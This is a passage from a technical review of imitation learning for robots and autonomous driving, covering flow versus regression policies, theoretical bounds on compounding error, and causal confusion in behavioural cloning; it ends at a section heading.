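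They also tested whether flow policies use several strategies. If a policy swerves left half the time and right half the time, the average of many of its actions should work badly. So they had the policy draw 64 actions for each observation and carry out the average. In another version, the policy always started from zero noise.

| Task | Random start | Start at zero | Average of 64 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
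| Pushing the T-shaped block | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Kitchen tasks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Hanging up a tool | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Averaging hardly changed the scores. When Pan and colleagues plotted the actions the policy sampled in ambiguous situations, they found a single cluster each time, even where the T-shaped block could be pushed from either side. *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2026) repeated the averaging test on large pretrained robot models and also found little loss of performance.

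Another test by Pan and colleagues gave a less clear result. They replaced the human demonstrators with a trained flow policy that always started from zero noise, so that the new recordings contained no variation in strategy. Flow had succeeded 78% of the time and regression 58% on the human data, compared with 72% and 64% on the new data. Pan and colleagues emphasise that flow still did better, but the gap shrank from 20 points to 8, which suggests that variation among the human demonstrators accounted for part of the original gap.

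#### Tasks with more than one good answer

The benchmarks may explain much of the disagreement. Datres and colleagues estimated how many distinct actions each dataset contains for similar observations. Their estimates for Push-T, the block-pushing task, were between 1.01 and 1.07, and the highest for any simulated robot benchmark was 1.23. Regression was competitive on these tasks, which fits Pan and colleagues' results.

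Datres and colleagues then recorded a surgical robot grasping tissue in one of two ways. This dataset scored 2.27 when they looked 30 steps ahead. Regression averaged the two grasps and failed every time. One of the hidden-code policies learned only one grasp but succeeded in 85% of trials. To complete the task, a policy had to avoid averaging the grasps, but it did not have to learn both.

Machado and Antonelo found a similar pattern in simulated driving. A regression network learned to follow a route but could not represent both a left and a right turn at the same junction. A diffusion policy represented both turns but drove less consistently through a series of junctions. They added a regression loss to the diffusion policy's training to help the network learn useful features from the images, and dropped the regression part when the policy drove. On a separate test designed to have several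 right answers, the combination had 85% less error than regression and about 10% less than diffusion alone.

Most tasks need this flexibility only occasionally. Jia and colleagues give the example of a route that forks at one point and passes through a narrow gate at another. Random starts help at the fork, but elsewhere they mainly slow training. Their policy learns how much randomness to use at each moment and otherwise starts from the robot's recent movements. In four real-world tasks, it raised the average success rate by 16.67% over a standard flow policy and cut the computing delay by 83.20%.

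#### Why the variety gets lost

Policies trained on recordings of people settle on one action, even though people vary in how they do things. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to how researchers collect the data. A recording has one action for each moment, and with camera images almost no observation occurs twice. The data is therefore equally consistent with a demonstrator who chooses at random and one who always reacts differently to tiny differences in the image. With little data, a diffusion policy tends to memorise the single action it saw. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) also proposes memorisation as a plausible reason for such policies' strong results in familiar situations.

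Chew Chia and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with four valid answers, keeping the total at 1,000 recorded actions. With 1,000 observations and one action for each, the policy always gave the same answer to a given observation. With only 10 observations and 100 actions for each, it used all four answers equally. When the total was raised to 100,000 actions, one per observation was enough, and recording several for each no longer had an advantage. Too little data may not be the only cause, however. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that standard diffusion training can lose strategies even when the recordings contain them in equal numbers.

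Losing this variety may not matter for a robot that only has to finish a task, but it matters when another program picks the best of several proposals. In a simulated truck-unloading example, the standard policy proposed the same grasp all ten times. A policy trained on repeated answers from the demonstrator proposed three of the four possible grasps, and choosing among its proposals gave substantially better results. This data requires asking the demonstrator again from exactly the same situation, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a person steering a real robot.

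#### What helps on precise tasks

None of this explains why flow does better on precise tasks where the recordings show little variety. Pan and colleagues attribute this to two features of its training: the network refines its answer over several passes, and it is trained on noisy inputs. To test this, they built a policy with only those two features. The first pass predicts the action from the observation, and the second pass receives both the observation and that prediction and corrects it. During training, the second pass receives a blend of 90% recorded action and 10% noise instead of the prediction, and both passes are trained to output the recorded action. The finished policy involves no randomness and would still go straight ahead at the obstacle.

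This two-pass policy performed about as well as flow. On four groups of tasks from the LIBERO robot benchmark, it averaged 92.7%, compared with 92.5% for flow and 90.6% for regression with squared error. Using only the noise did no better than regression, and using only the second pass did worse.

Zhou and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the assumption behind squared error that errors follow a bell curve of fixed width. They measured the errors of trained robot policies and found far more large ones than a bell curve allows, and the size of a typical error varied with the situation. Under squared error, an error of 10 moves the weights ten times as much as an error of 1, so a few unusual moments dominate training and the network fits the rest less well. Flow training is less sensitive to this because the network is often given a lightly blurred copy of the right answer,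 which keeps its errors small even when the action is unusual.

If that is right, a better loss should help regression without any noise or extra passes. Zhou and colleagues had the network predict the typical size of its error along with the action, and replaced the bell curve with a Student-t distribution, which gives large errors a higher probability. The new loss multiplies the effect of each error by (c + 1)/(c + s), where s is the squared error relative to its predicted size and c is a constant. With c = 1, this factor is 1 for an error of the predicted size and about 0.02 for an error ten times as large, so the larger error changes the network's weights only a fifth as much.

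On nine tasks from the RoboMimic benchmark, the best versions of this policy succeeded 95.3% of the time with one type of network, compared with 93.8% for diffusion and 81.7% for squared error. With another type, diffusion was slightly ahead, at 94.3% to 91.9%. Squared error trailed diffusion by 12 points on the first type of network, which is more than Pan and colleagues' overall results would suggest, but RoboMimic includes several of the tasks requiring precision on which they also found regression weaker.

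The two explanations are compatible, and nobody has yet tested them against each other thoroughly enough to choose between them. Some evidence also suggests that flow's advantage lies outside the recorded situations. *Action-to-Action Flow Matching* (2026) compared flow and regression on closing a box, using otherwise identical networks. Both did well in the conditions they had trained on, but flow did better when the conditions changed.

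Pan and colleagues' measurements on the tool-hanging task support the same conclusion. Regression, flow and the two-pass policy had about the same error on held-out demonstrations, so this error could not predict which would succeed. When the researchers nudged the robot off the recorded path, regression's actions strayed further than those of the other two from anything the demonstrators had done in nearby situations. Pan and colleagues do not know why the extra pass keeps the actions closer to the demonstrations.

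## Why do small errors grow when the network acts on its own?

ALVINN needed shifted images because the camera on a drifting van records the road from positions the driver was never in. A network is less reliable in those positions, so its next error may take the van further from the driver's path. The difference between the recorded situations and those that occur when the network is in use is called *distribution shift*, and the resulting growth of error over a rollout is called *compounding error*.

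Theorists have proved that the damage from small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, with the square of the length, in proportion to it, or not at all. The results differ because the proofs rest on different assumptions about the demonstrator, the network and the actions.

### One mistake in a thousand

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound on this growth. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. For a van, the cost could be 1 for every step off the road. Let ε be the fraction of steps in which the network would have chosen a different action from the demonstrator while the demonstrator was in control. When the network takes control, its expected total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε.

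The derivation is short if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. Let ε₁ be the error rate at step 1, ε₂ the rate at step 2, and so on. Until its first mistake, the network has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it has met only the demonstrator's situations. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t. The recording puts no limit on what happens afterwards. At worst, the network loses 1 at that step and at every later one, which makes T − t + 1 in total. Adding up all the steps gives

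extra cost ≤ ε₁ × T + ε₂ × (T − 1) + … + ε_T × 1 ≤ T × (ε₁ + … + ε_T) = T × Tε = T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can spoil.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, illustrate the bound with a task that a single mistake loses for good. If the network errs with probability ε at every step, the expected cost is

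T − (1 − ε) × (1 − (1 − ε)^T) / ε

With instant recovery, each mistake would cost only 1, and the expected cost would be Tε. For a network that makes one mistake in a thousand steps, the numbers are:

| Horizon | One mistake loses the task | Instant recovery | The bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 steps | 368 | 1 | 1,000 |

Making the task ten times as long multiplies the average number of steps spent in error by 75 if the network never recovers from a mistake, but only by 10 if it recovers at once. ALVINN's half-mile drives took about 2,250 steering decisions. If each decision had carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of putting the van off the road for good, the van would have been off the road for about 1,356 of them on average.

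When mistakes are fatal, longer tasks also require greater accuracy. To lose no more than about 1% of its steps, a network can make one mistake in 5,000 steps if the task is 100 steps long, but only one in 50,000 if it is 1,000 steps long.

Mistakes can grow quadratically even when the network can recover from them. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a network predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The formula for the expected number of mistakes fits a simple process in which a slip makes all later answers wrong until another slip, by chance, makes them right again. With ε = 0.001, the formula gives 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000.

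A driver who drifts can usually steer back, so the bound of T²ε is often far too high. Ross and colleagues also proved a bound of uTε, where u is an upper limit on the total damage from one wrong action if the demonstrator then takes over. But ε in that bound is the error rate in the situations the network itself reaches, which recordings of the demonstrator do not measure.

### Can another method do better with the same recordings?

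The T²ε bound assumes a network with a given error rate, so it does not show whether a better method could learn more from the same demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell's example of quadratic growth does not show this either because, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, ordinary behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator perfectly in that example after a single demonstration.

Rajaraman and colleagues therefore looked for a limit that applies to every method. They considered tasks with S possible situations, where the right action in a situation may be different at every time step. A learner receives n recorded runs. At any given step, it may meet a situation that none of the n runs contained at that step, and the chance of this can be as high as roughly S/n. The learner then has to guess, and in the hardest tasks a wrong guess spoils the rest of the run. Putting S/n in place of ε in the classic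 bound gives a cost of about

S × T² / n

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor. Behavioural cloning achieves it when the demonstrator is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same situation at the same step. For these tasks, the quadratic growth therefore comes from the lack of information in the recordings. Even a learner that can ask the demonstrator what to do during its own runs has the same worst case.

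If the exact probabilities of each action leading from one situation to another are known, Rajaraman and colleagues' method can use them to reduce how far the network falls short of the demonstrator to about S × T^1.5 / n. The method copies the demonstrator wherever the recording has an example, and elsewhere chooses actions that make the network's runs resemble the demonstrator's overall.

### Counting bad runs instead of bad steps

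Suppose a network makes 1,000 mistakes in 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps each, an error rate of 0.001. The mistakes could all fall in one run, leaving the other 999 perfect, or every run could contain one. The T²ε bound has to allow for the second case, because the error rate is the same in both.

Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that training on recordings limits how evenly mistakes are spread across runs. If a mistake would occur in many runs, the recordings are likely to contain the situation where it occurs, so training can correct it. Most of the mistakes that remain affect few runs.

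A simple case shows why the horizon drops out. Suppose that training chooses from M candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's. Take a candidate that would make at least one mistake in a fraction p of runs. The chance that it nevertheless agrees with a deterministic demonstrator throughout all n recorded runs is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). The chance that any candidate this bad survives is then at most M × e^(−pn). Setting that chance to a small number δ gives

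p = ln(M/δ) / n

With a million candidates, 1,000 recorded runs and δ = 0.05, p is about 0.017. So with 95% confidence, a policy that fits all the recordings goes wrong in at most 1.7% of runs, whether a run has 50 steps or 50,000.

This calculation counts the runs in which the network would act differently from the demonstrator while the demonstrator is in control. The count is the same with the network in control, because the two produce identical runs until their actions first differ. Distribution shift begins only after that first difference, when the run already counts as bad.

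If R is the most a run can earn, the network's expected reward is at most R × p below the demonstrator's. In a task that ends in success (1) or failure (0), R is 1, so the shortfall is at most 0.017 at any horizon. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals the horizon T, and the shortfall can reach 17 when T is 1,000. This bound grows in proportion to T rather than T².

A real network seldom fits every recorded action exactly, so Foster and colleagues' main theorem uses log loss, the negative log-probability of the recorded actions. Added up over a run, log loss measures how probable the network makes the demonstrator's whole sequence of actions. Minimising it therefore fits the distribution of complete runs, even though the computer adds up the loss one step at a time. For a deterministic demonstrator, the theorem limits the shortfall to

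8R × ln(2M/δ) / n

For the same million candidates and 1,000 runs, the limit is 0.14 × R. This is looser than in the simple case, but the formula still does not contain T. The limit also holds approximately when training stops a little short of the lowest possible loss.

The formula is more useful for showing how the error changes as the task gets longer than for estimating the size of the error in a real network. For a network with ten million 16-bit weights, ln M is about 110 million, and the bound would be uninformative until the recording contained several hundred million runs. Finer measures of a network's flexibility give smaller numbers.

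### Why both results are right

In Rajaraman and colleagues' tasks, the rule can change at every time step. With S situations and A actions, this raises the number of candidate policies from A^S to A^(S × T) for a run of T steps. The logarithm of that number, ln M, is then T times as large, which puts a factor of T back into Foster and colleagues' bound.

For a deterministic demonstrator, the shortfall therefore depends on the horizon as follows:

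| | One network for all steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward has a fixed limit | No dependence | Proportional to T |
| Reward at every step | Proportional to T | Proportional to T² |

Most networks used in practice belong in the left-hand column. A driving network uses the same weights throughout, so it can learn from a curve recorded five seconds into one drive how to steer fifty seconds into another. With a separate policy for each step, the fiftieth policy could learn only from what happened at step 50 of each recording. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee slower growth than in proportion to T for a shared network, even if the method can query the demonstrator.

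The left-hand column also requires that the network can represent the demonstrator's policy. It cannot if the demonstrator relied on something missing from the observations, such as the pilots' aiming point. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, showed that in such cases training with log loss can produce a poor policy even when a much better one is available. They measure the distance between two policies by comparing the distributions of complete runs they produce. If the best available policy is at a squared distance of d from the demonstrator's, training may return one at about d × T, up to the maximum, where T is the horizon. With d = 0.001 and T = 1,000, a nearly perfect policy exists, but training could return one that hardly resembles the demonstrator's.

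Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that changing the loss does not remove the factor of T if training adds up a separate loss for each step. A method that compares whole runs could avoid this factor in principle but is impractical to compute.

### Demonstrators who act at random

The same person acts differently from one run to the next, so one disagreement does not show that the copy is bad. The learner has to compare how often each action occurs, which takes more data, just as it takes thousands of tosses to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time.

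For a random demonstrator, Foster and colleagues' bound on the shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of recorded runs. Halving the shortfall therefore takes about four times as many runs, rather than twice as many as for a deterministic demonstrator. The horizon still has no effect if the total reward has a fixed limit. But if every step can earn a reward, the number of runs needed for a given shortfall can grow with T², even for a shared network. Foster and colleagues proved that no method avoids this in the worst case.

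The worst case requires random choices that strongly affect later reward. If a driver passes an obstacle on the left or the right at random and both ways are equally good, the choice has no effect on later reward. When each choice changes the expected later reward by no more than a fixed amount, the number of runs needed grows only in proportion to T.

All of these bounds compare the network with the demonstrator as recorded, including slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets the harder target of matching what the demonstrator would have achieved without slips. In its model, the demonstrator takes the intended action with probability 1 − η and otherwise does something else. A learner that has only recordings may need a number of runs that grows roughly as 1/(1 − η)^T, where T is the horizon. With an average of one slip per hundred steps, that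 factor is about 3 for a horizon of 100 and about 23,000 for a horizon of 1,000.

The factor is also the average number of runs needed to get one without a slip. In the hardest tasks a slip changes everything that follows, so clean examples of the later steps are extremely rare. Asking the demonstrator what to do in situations the network reaches reduces the growth from exponential to at most about T², even if the answers contain slips at the same rate.

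### Testing the log-loss result

Foster and colleagues tested their theorem in two standard simulations, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps. In Walker2d, a two-legged figure must move its six joints to walk to the right. In the Atari game BeamRider, the player shoots enemies, and the network takes the screen image as input and selects one of nine actions. The demonstrators were networks trained by reinforcement learning, and they always took their top-ranked action. The copies had the same structure as the demonstrators but started from random weights. Foster and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that the demonstrator's average total stayed the same at every horizon.

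For a given number of recorded runs, the shortfall was about the same at all horizons in Walker2d and slightly smaller at longer horizons in BeamRider. Foster and colleagues suggest that this is because a longer run contains more pairs of observations and actions, all of which help train the same network.

Two other tasks did become harder to copy as they got longer. When a small language model had to close a series of brackets in the right order, its shortfall clearly increased with the horizon. When a car had to change lanes to avoid obstacles, the shortfall increased only slightly. The researchers attribute both increases to the demonstrator's policy becoming more complex. In support, they found that a measure of complexity based on the size of the demonstrator's weights grew a lot with the horizon in the bracket task and only a little in the driving task.

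These experiments were a favourable test because the demonstrators were deterministic networks that the copies could represent exactly. Neither condition holds for a person steering a robot. The experiments show that long tasks do not by themselves cause compounding error, but they cannot show how often it occurs with human demonstrators.

On Walker2d, log loss and squared error produced about equally good walkers. During a training run with log loss, the loss on held-out demonstrations was a good guide to the reward in rollouts. But with squared error, versions of the network with nearly the same held-out loss earned quite different rewards, much as Pan and colleagues found for robots hanging up a tool.

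### When actions are continuous

Both the T²ε bound and the calculation with M candidates depend on how often the network chooses exactly the demonstrator's action. This works for key presses, but a network that steers by a continuous angle will almost never match the driver exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner gets within about 1/n of the right number after n examples, yet its chance of an exact match stays at zero. Its error rate ε is then 1, and the resulting bound of T² is uninformative because the total loss can't exceed T anyway.

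For continuous actions, the useful question is how far the network's run moves away from the demonstrator's. Let e(t) be the distance between them at step t. Suppose that every action adds a new error δ, and that the existing distance changes by a factor a at each step:

e(t + 1) = a × e(t) + δ

If the distance starts at zero, after 50 steps it is about 10δ for a = 0.9, 50δ for a = 1, and 1,164δ for a = 1.1. If δ is a millimetre, these distances are 1 centimetre, 5 centimetres and 1.16 metres. The network adds the same new error at each step in all three cases, so the distances differ only because old errors shrink in the first case, stay the same in the second and grow in the third.

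The factor a depends on the policy as well as the machine. In the gradient-descent example, the driver steers the van back by half its offset. If each step moves the van sideways by the amount of steering, the offset halves at every step, so a = 0.5. The more flexible network with c = −2 also had zero loss on the three recorded offsets, but close to the middle of the road its steering is about +1.5 times the offset, so a is about 2.5. An offset of 1 millimetre then grows to about 10 centimetres in five steps.

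Simchowitz and colleagues proved that a simple copy of the demonstrator can suffer an error that grows exponentially with the horizon, even when the system it controls is stable in a strong sense. In the systems they considered, if two runs receive the same inputs from different starting points, the distance between them shrinks exponentially, and the effect of a single wrong input fades in the same way. They required this both for the system left alone and for the system under the demonstrator's control.

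A simple copy in this sense is smooth, so its response cannot bend too sharply. It also has no memory, and any random noise it adds does not depend on the situation. For some tasks, every such copy has an error in use at least about 1.05^T times the error achievable on the demonstrator's situations, where T is the horizon, until it reaches a cap set by how sharply the policy can bend. This factor is about 130 for a horizon of 100 and 17,000 for a horizon of 200. The result covers every method that learns only from recordings, including methods that infer a reward from them.

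#### Two systems that look the same

The proof uses two systems that produce identical recordings but need different responses to a disturbance. Setting the parameter in Simchowitz and colleagues' construction to 0.4 gives an example that can be checked by hand. Two numbers, p and q, describe the situation, and the controls u and v are added to them at each step:

- System A: new p = 1.4p + 0.6q + u, and new q = −0.6p + 0.2q + v
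- System B: new p = −0.9p + 0.6q + u, and new q = 0.2q + v

Without control, p and q return to zero in both systems. The demonstrator for A uses u = −1.4p − 0.6q and v = 0.6p. The demonstrator for B uses u = 0.9p − 0.6q and v = 0. In both systems, the demonstrator's control brings p to zero in one step and reduces q to a fifth of its value.

Now suppose that p is zero at the start of every recording. In both A and B, p then stays at zero, u is −0.6q, v is 0, and q shrinks by the same factor, so the recordings are identical. A network can learn how to respond to q, but the recordings contain no information about how to respond to p or which system produced them.

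Close to zero, a smooth copy's response to p is roughly proportional to p, so u is roughly kp − 0.6q for some number k. Each step then multiplies p by 1.4 + k in system A and by k − 0.9 in system B. p shrinks in A only if k is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in B only if k is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of k works for both. The best compromise is k = −0.25, but the size of p then grows by 15% per step in either system, or more than a thousandfold in 50 steps.

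Both systems would be safe if the network did nothing, but copying the demonstrator is unsafe. In system A, q normally keeps p under control, but the demonstrator's −0.6q term cancels the effect of q on p. The demonstrator therefore has to correct p directly, and none of the recordings show how to do this.

Errors start to grow as soon as a rollout moves p even slightly away from zero. In the full construction, some runs begin elsewhere and need a first action that a network can learn only approximately. The demonstrator takes exactly this action and arrives at p = 0, while the copy arrives close to zero and its error then grows.

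The argument depends on the engineer not knowing which system the network controls. If the engineer knew that it was A, training could consider only policies that keep A stable, and the exponential growth would disappear. For systems that may be unstable when left alone, Simchowitz and colleagues proved a harsher result, that on some tasks the error can double at every step, whatever policy a method learns from the recordings.

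#### More complicated copies and better recordings

In the stable case, this particular construction fails if any one of the three restrictions on simple copies is dropped. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a single number x that becomes either 2x + u or −2x + u at each step (they write a general factor in place of the 2), and the learner does not know which. No response in fixed proportion to x works for both. But a policy that uses u = −2x at one step and u = 2x at the next brings x to zero within two steps in either case. A policy with memory could also infer the sign from the effect of its first action.

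They then trained networks on a difficult stable system of the kind used in the proof. With ordinary squared-error cloning, rollout error rose during training even as error on held-out data fell. Random actions did better than all the learned policies, because the system settles down if nobody interferes systematically. Diffusion policies did better than ordinary cloning, and predicting action chunks (short sequences carried out without new observations) helped further. The demonstrator had only one action for each situation, so the diffusion policies' advantage did not come from representing several strategies. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that such policies can do better on robot tasks even when they settle on a single way of acting.

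Better recordings can remove the problem for simple copies too. If the recordings of systems A and B had included small disturbances to p, they would have shown the demonstrator responding to a disturbance of 0.01 with −0.014 in one system and +0.009 in the other. Simchowitz and colleagues proved a general version of this. It requires that the demonstrations spread smoothly over the surrounding situations in every direction, that the demonstrator and the copy both have smooth policies, and that the demonstrator keeps the system stable. Once the copy's error on the demonstrations is small enough, its error in use grows at most in proportion to the horizon, even if the system would be unstable without the demonstrator.

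That gives a mathematical reason why Pomerleau's shifted images and the pilot's repeated course corrections were useful. But covering every direction is much harder for a robot hand than for a van on a road, because a hand and an object can be out of place in many more ways.

#### Sorting continuous actions into bins

Continuous actions can also be divided into bins, so that exact matches become possible again. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, worked out when this helps. With bins, log loss controls the error in choosing the bin, as in Foster and colleagues' theorem. But the machine carries out the bin's representative value instead of the demonstrator's exact action, and adding demonstrations doesn't remove this rounding error.

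Cao and Xie proved that the effect of rounding grows no faster than some fixed power of the horizon T if the system is stable under the demonstrator's control and a small change in the situation barely changes the probabilities of the demonstrator's binned actions. The second condition is stricter than ordinary smoothness, which only requires that the action itself change little. They showed that ordinary smoothness still allows exponential growth. Fixed bins are safer than learned codes because learned codes can have a small average rounding error and still assign very different actions to neighbouring situations.

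### Which assumptions fit text, games and robots?

Text comes closest to meeting the conditions for Foster and colleagues' result. A language model chooses from a fixed list of words and word fragments, uses the same weights at every position, and is trained with log loss. The effect of each action is known exactly, because the new word is added to the text so far. The assumptions about the demonstrator are less realistic. Writers vary and make mistakes, and no model of limited size can represent all of them exactly. The slower rate for random demonstrators is therefore relevant, as is Rohatgi and colleagues' factor of T.

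Games with a few buttons also fit the log-loss theory well, and a match that ends in a win or a loss has a fixed limit on its total reward. The BeamRider results support the theory under ideal conditions, with a trained network as the demonstrator. Human players are less consistent than that network, and a screen image may not show everything a player remembers. Mouse movements are continuous, so even a policy that sorts them into bins has some rounding error.

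Robots are the main case for the continuous theory, because an arm moves by continuous amounts and engineers rarely know exactly how an object will slide or bend when the gripper touches it. But the exponential result is a worst case, and Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, showed no such growth over 500 steps. Whether errors grow depends partly on the robot's low-level controller, which turns target positions into motor forces. In *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, Seo (2026) calculated how this controller amplifies errors in a copied policy. Soft, heavily damped settings gave the tightest limit on failures and stiff, lightly damped ones the loosest, so ranking the settings by held-out loss alone can give the wrong order.

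Human operators also break the assumption, shared by most of these proofs, that the demonstrator responds only to the present situation. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, trained networks on human demonstrations of 90 simulated robot tasks. The networks predicted an operator's action best from the observation ten steps earlier, and less well from the current one. Like the pilots, the operators took time to react, so they were responding to what they had seen a moment before. A network that receives only the latest image may therefore be unable to copy them exactly, however much data it has.

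## When does the network learn the wrong cause of an action?

Researchers have repeatedly found that giving the network earlier images, the robot's speed or the last action taken can make it act worse, even when it predicts the recordings better. An engineer might add these inputs if the person steering the robot reacts to what they saw a moment ago.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem using two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives the whole camera image, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, while the other receives the image with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but only the network with the masked image drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. Researchers call this *causal confusion*,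 which means that the network acts on something that accompanied the demonstrator's action but did not cause it.

The mistake adds very little error on the recordings. Suppose that a pedestrian blocks the road in 20 consecutive frames out of 1,000, that the driver brakes in exactly those 20, and that the brake light shows whether the brake was on one frame earlier. The rule "brake when the light is on" agrees with the driver in 99.8% of frames. It is wrong only in the first frame with the pedestrian, when the light is still off, and in the first frame after the pedestrian has gone, when the light is still on. In a rollout, the light is off at the start, so a network that follows this rule never brakes. Testing on held-out demonstrations does not reveal the problem, because the light accompanies braking there too.

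### Extra inputs that make the copy worse

De Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), making a one-legged robot hop (Hopper), and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrators were networks trained by reinforcement learning. One copy of each demonstrator received the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input, shown in the games as a small number on the screen. The other copy received random noise instead or, in the games, the unaltered screen. Both copies had the same structure and learned from the same demonstrations, and both reached almost zero error on held-out data.

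Copies that did not receive the previous action as an input approached the demonstrator's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. Those that did receive it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the copy that received the previous action predicted held-out actions better than the other copy but played worse.

The researchers had planted the misleading input in these tests, but it can also arise naturally. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Adding the car's recent path to the input improved predictions on held-out recordings. But when the network drove, its distance score fell from 269 to 145, and the average number of interventions rose from 1.3 to 2.9. Collisions roughly doubled, but this difference is less certain because the number of collisions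 varied so much.

### Finding the cause by intervention

A more careful analysis of the recordings may not reveal the real cause of an action. In MountainCar, the demonstrator's action depends on the car's position and speed, not on the previous action. De Haan and colleagues measured how much information each of these three variables gives about the action. The two causes scored 0.38 and 0.71 bits and the previous action scored 0.65, so the scores did not distinguish the causes from the previous action. A standard next step is to measure how much each variable adds once the previous observation and action are known. All three scores then fell below 0.03, because the current position and speed follow exactly from the previous ones and the previous action.

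The researchers therefore used interventions, which means changing something and observing the result. They first trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs. For each training example, they drew a random mask with one bit per variable, set the masked variables to zero, and gave the network the remaining variables and the mask. Each mask represents a guess about which variables cause the action, and the trained network contains a policy for every guess.

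To find the best mask, the computer runs the policy for one mask through a whole episode, records the total reward, and tries another. For the Atari games, a separate network first compressed each screen to 30 or 50 numbers. Even 30 numbers allow about a billion masks (2³⁰), far too many to try. The method therefore assumes that each number contributes a fixed amount to a mask's total reward. Linear regression estimates these amounts from the episodes run so far, and the search moves towards masks with high estimated rewards. If no reward is available, the researchers can ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most.

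On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of episodes were enough to identify the true causes and recover most of the lost reward. In Pong and UpNDown, the network performed as well as one trained on compressed screens without the previous action. Asking the demonstrator helped on MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games.

Besides the recording, this remedy needs either a reward or a demonstrator who can answer questions. It also works best when each input number represents one thing. Mixing MountainCar's three inputs so that every number contained a bit of each lowered the reward from −137 to −145 when the search ran episodes, and from −140 to −165 when it relied on the demonstrator's answers. Camera pixels have the same problem until another network separates them into meaningful variables.

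### Repeating the previous action

De Haan and colleagues deliberately included the previous action in the network's input, but a network can often infer it from other inputs. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, argue that this accounts for many reported cases of causal confusion. They expect this confusion when the demonstrator's actions change slowly and the last action can be inferred from the inputs. Two consecutive images can be enough, because the movement between them shows whether the car was braking.

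One example is a driver at a red light, who brakes in every frame until the light turns green and then presses the throttle in every frame. A network that always repeats the last action is wrong only once in this recording, but if it were driving, it would never leave the light.

Wen and colleagues tested for copying of past actions in six simulated robot tasks, using cloned networks that received the two latest observations. They trained a small separate network to predict each action from the previous nine actions alone. In all six tasks, it predicted the clone's actions better than the demonstrator's. Its squared error for the clone was about a third of its error for the demonstrator on HalfCheetah, a running robot, and about a fortieth on Humanoid. Some HalfCheetah clones never started to move, and a two-legged walker fell because its right knee stayed straight when it should have bent.

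The copy tended to earn a smaller share of the demonstrator's reward on tasks where its actions had become much more predictable than the demonstrator's. This correlation covers only six tasks, and copying is not the only possible reason for it, because a copy can also become more predictable by smoothing out random variation in the demonstrator's actions.

Wen and colleagues kept the earlier observations, which contain useful information such as the speed of the car in front, and trained a second network to stop the policy from copying the previous action. The policy first converts its observations into a set of internal numbers, and the second network predicts the previous action from them. Training penalises the policy when that prediction is accurate.

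Removing all information about the previous action would also remove much of what the network needs to predict the next one, because the two are usually almost the same. The opponent therefore also receives the correct next action. Information shared by both actions then no longer helps it, so the penalty applies only to information specific to the previous action. This method improved the copies' performance and, unlike de Haan and colleagues' remedy, needed only the recordings.

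### Staying stopped because the car is stopped

A driving network that receives the car's speed can get stuck at a traffic light, even if it receives no earlier images. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds while a computer records 10 images a second. The speed is zero in about 300 images, and the driver presses the throttle only in the last one. A network that has learned "if the speed is zero, do not accelerate" is right in all but one of them. The driver waits because the light is red, but the light takes up only a few pixels. Once the car stops for any reason, its speed is zero, so this network does not accelerate and the car stays where it is.

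*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) calls this the inertia problem and identifies it as a typical failure on the paper's NoCrash driving benchmark. The paper attributes it to a bias in the recordings, since most real driving consists of a few simple behaviours and the rest is a wide range of reactions to rare events. It warns that collecting more driving data can even make a network worse, because the common behaviours accumulate faster than the rare ones.

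### A drone that copied its own last command

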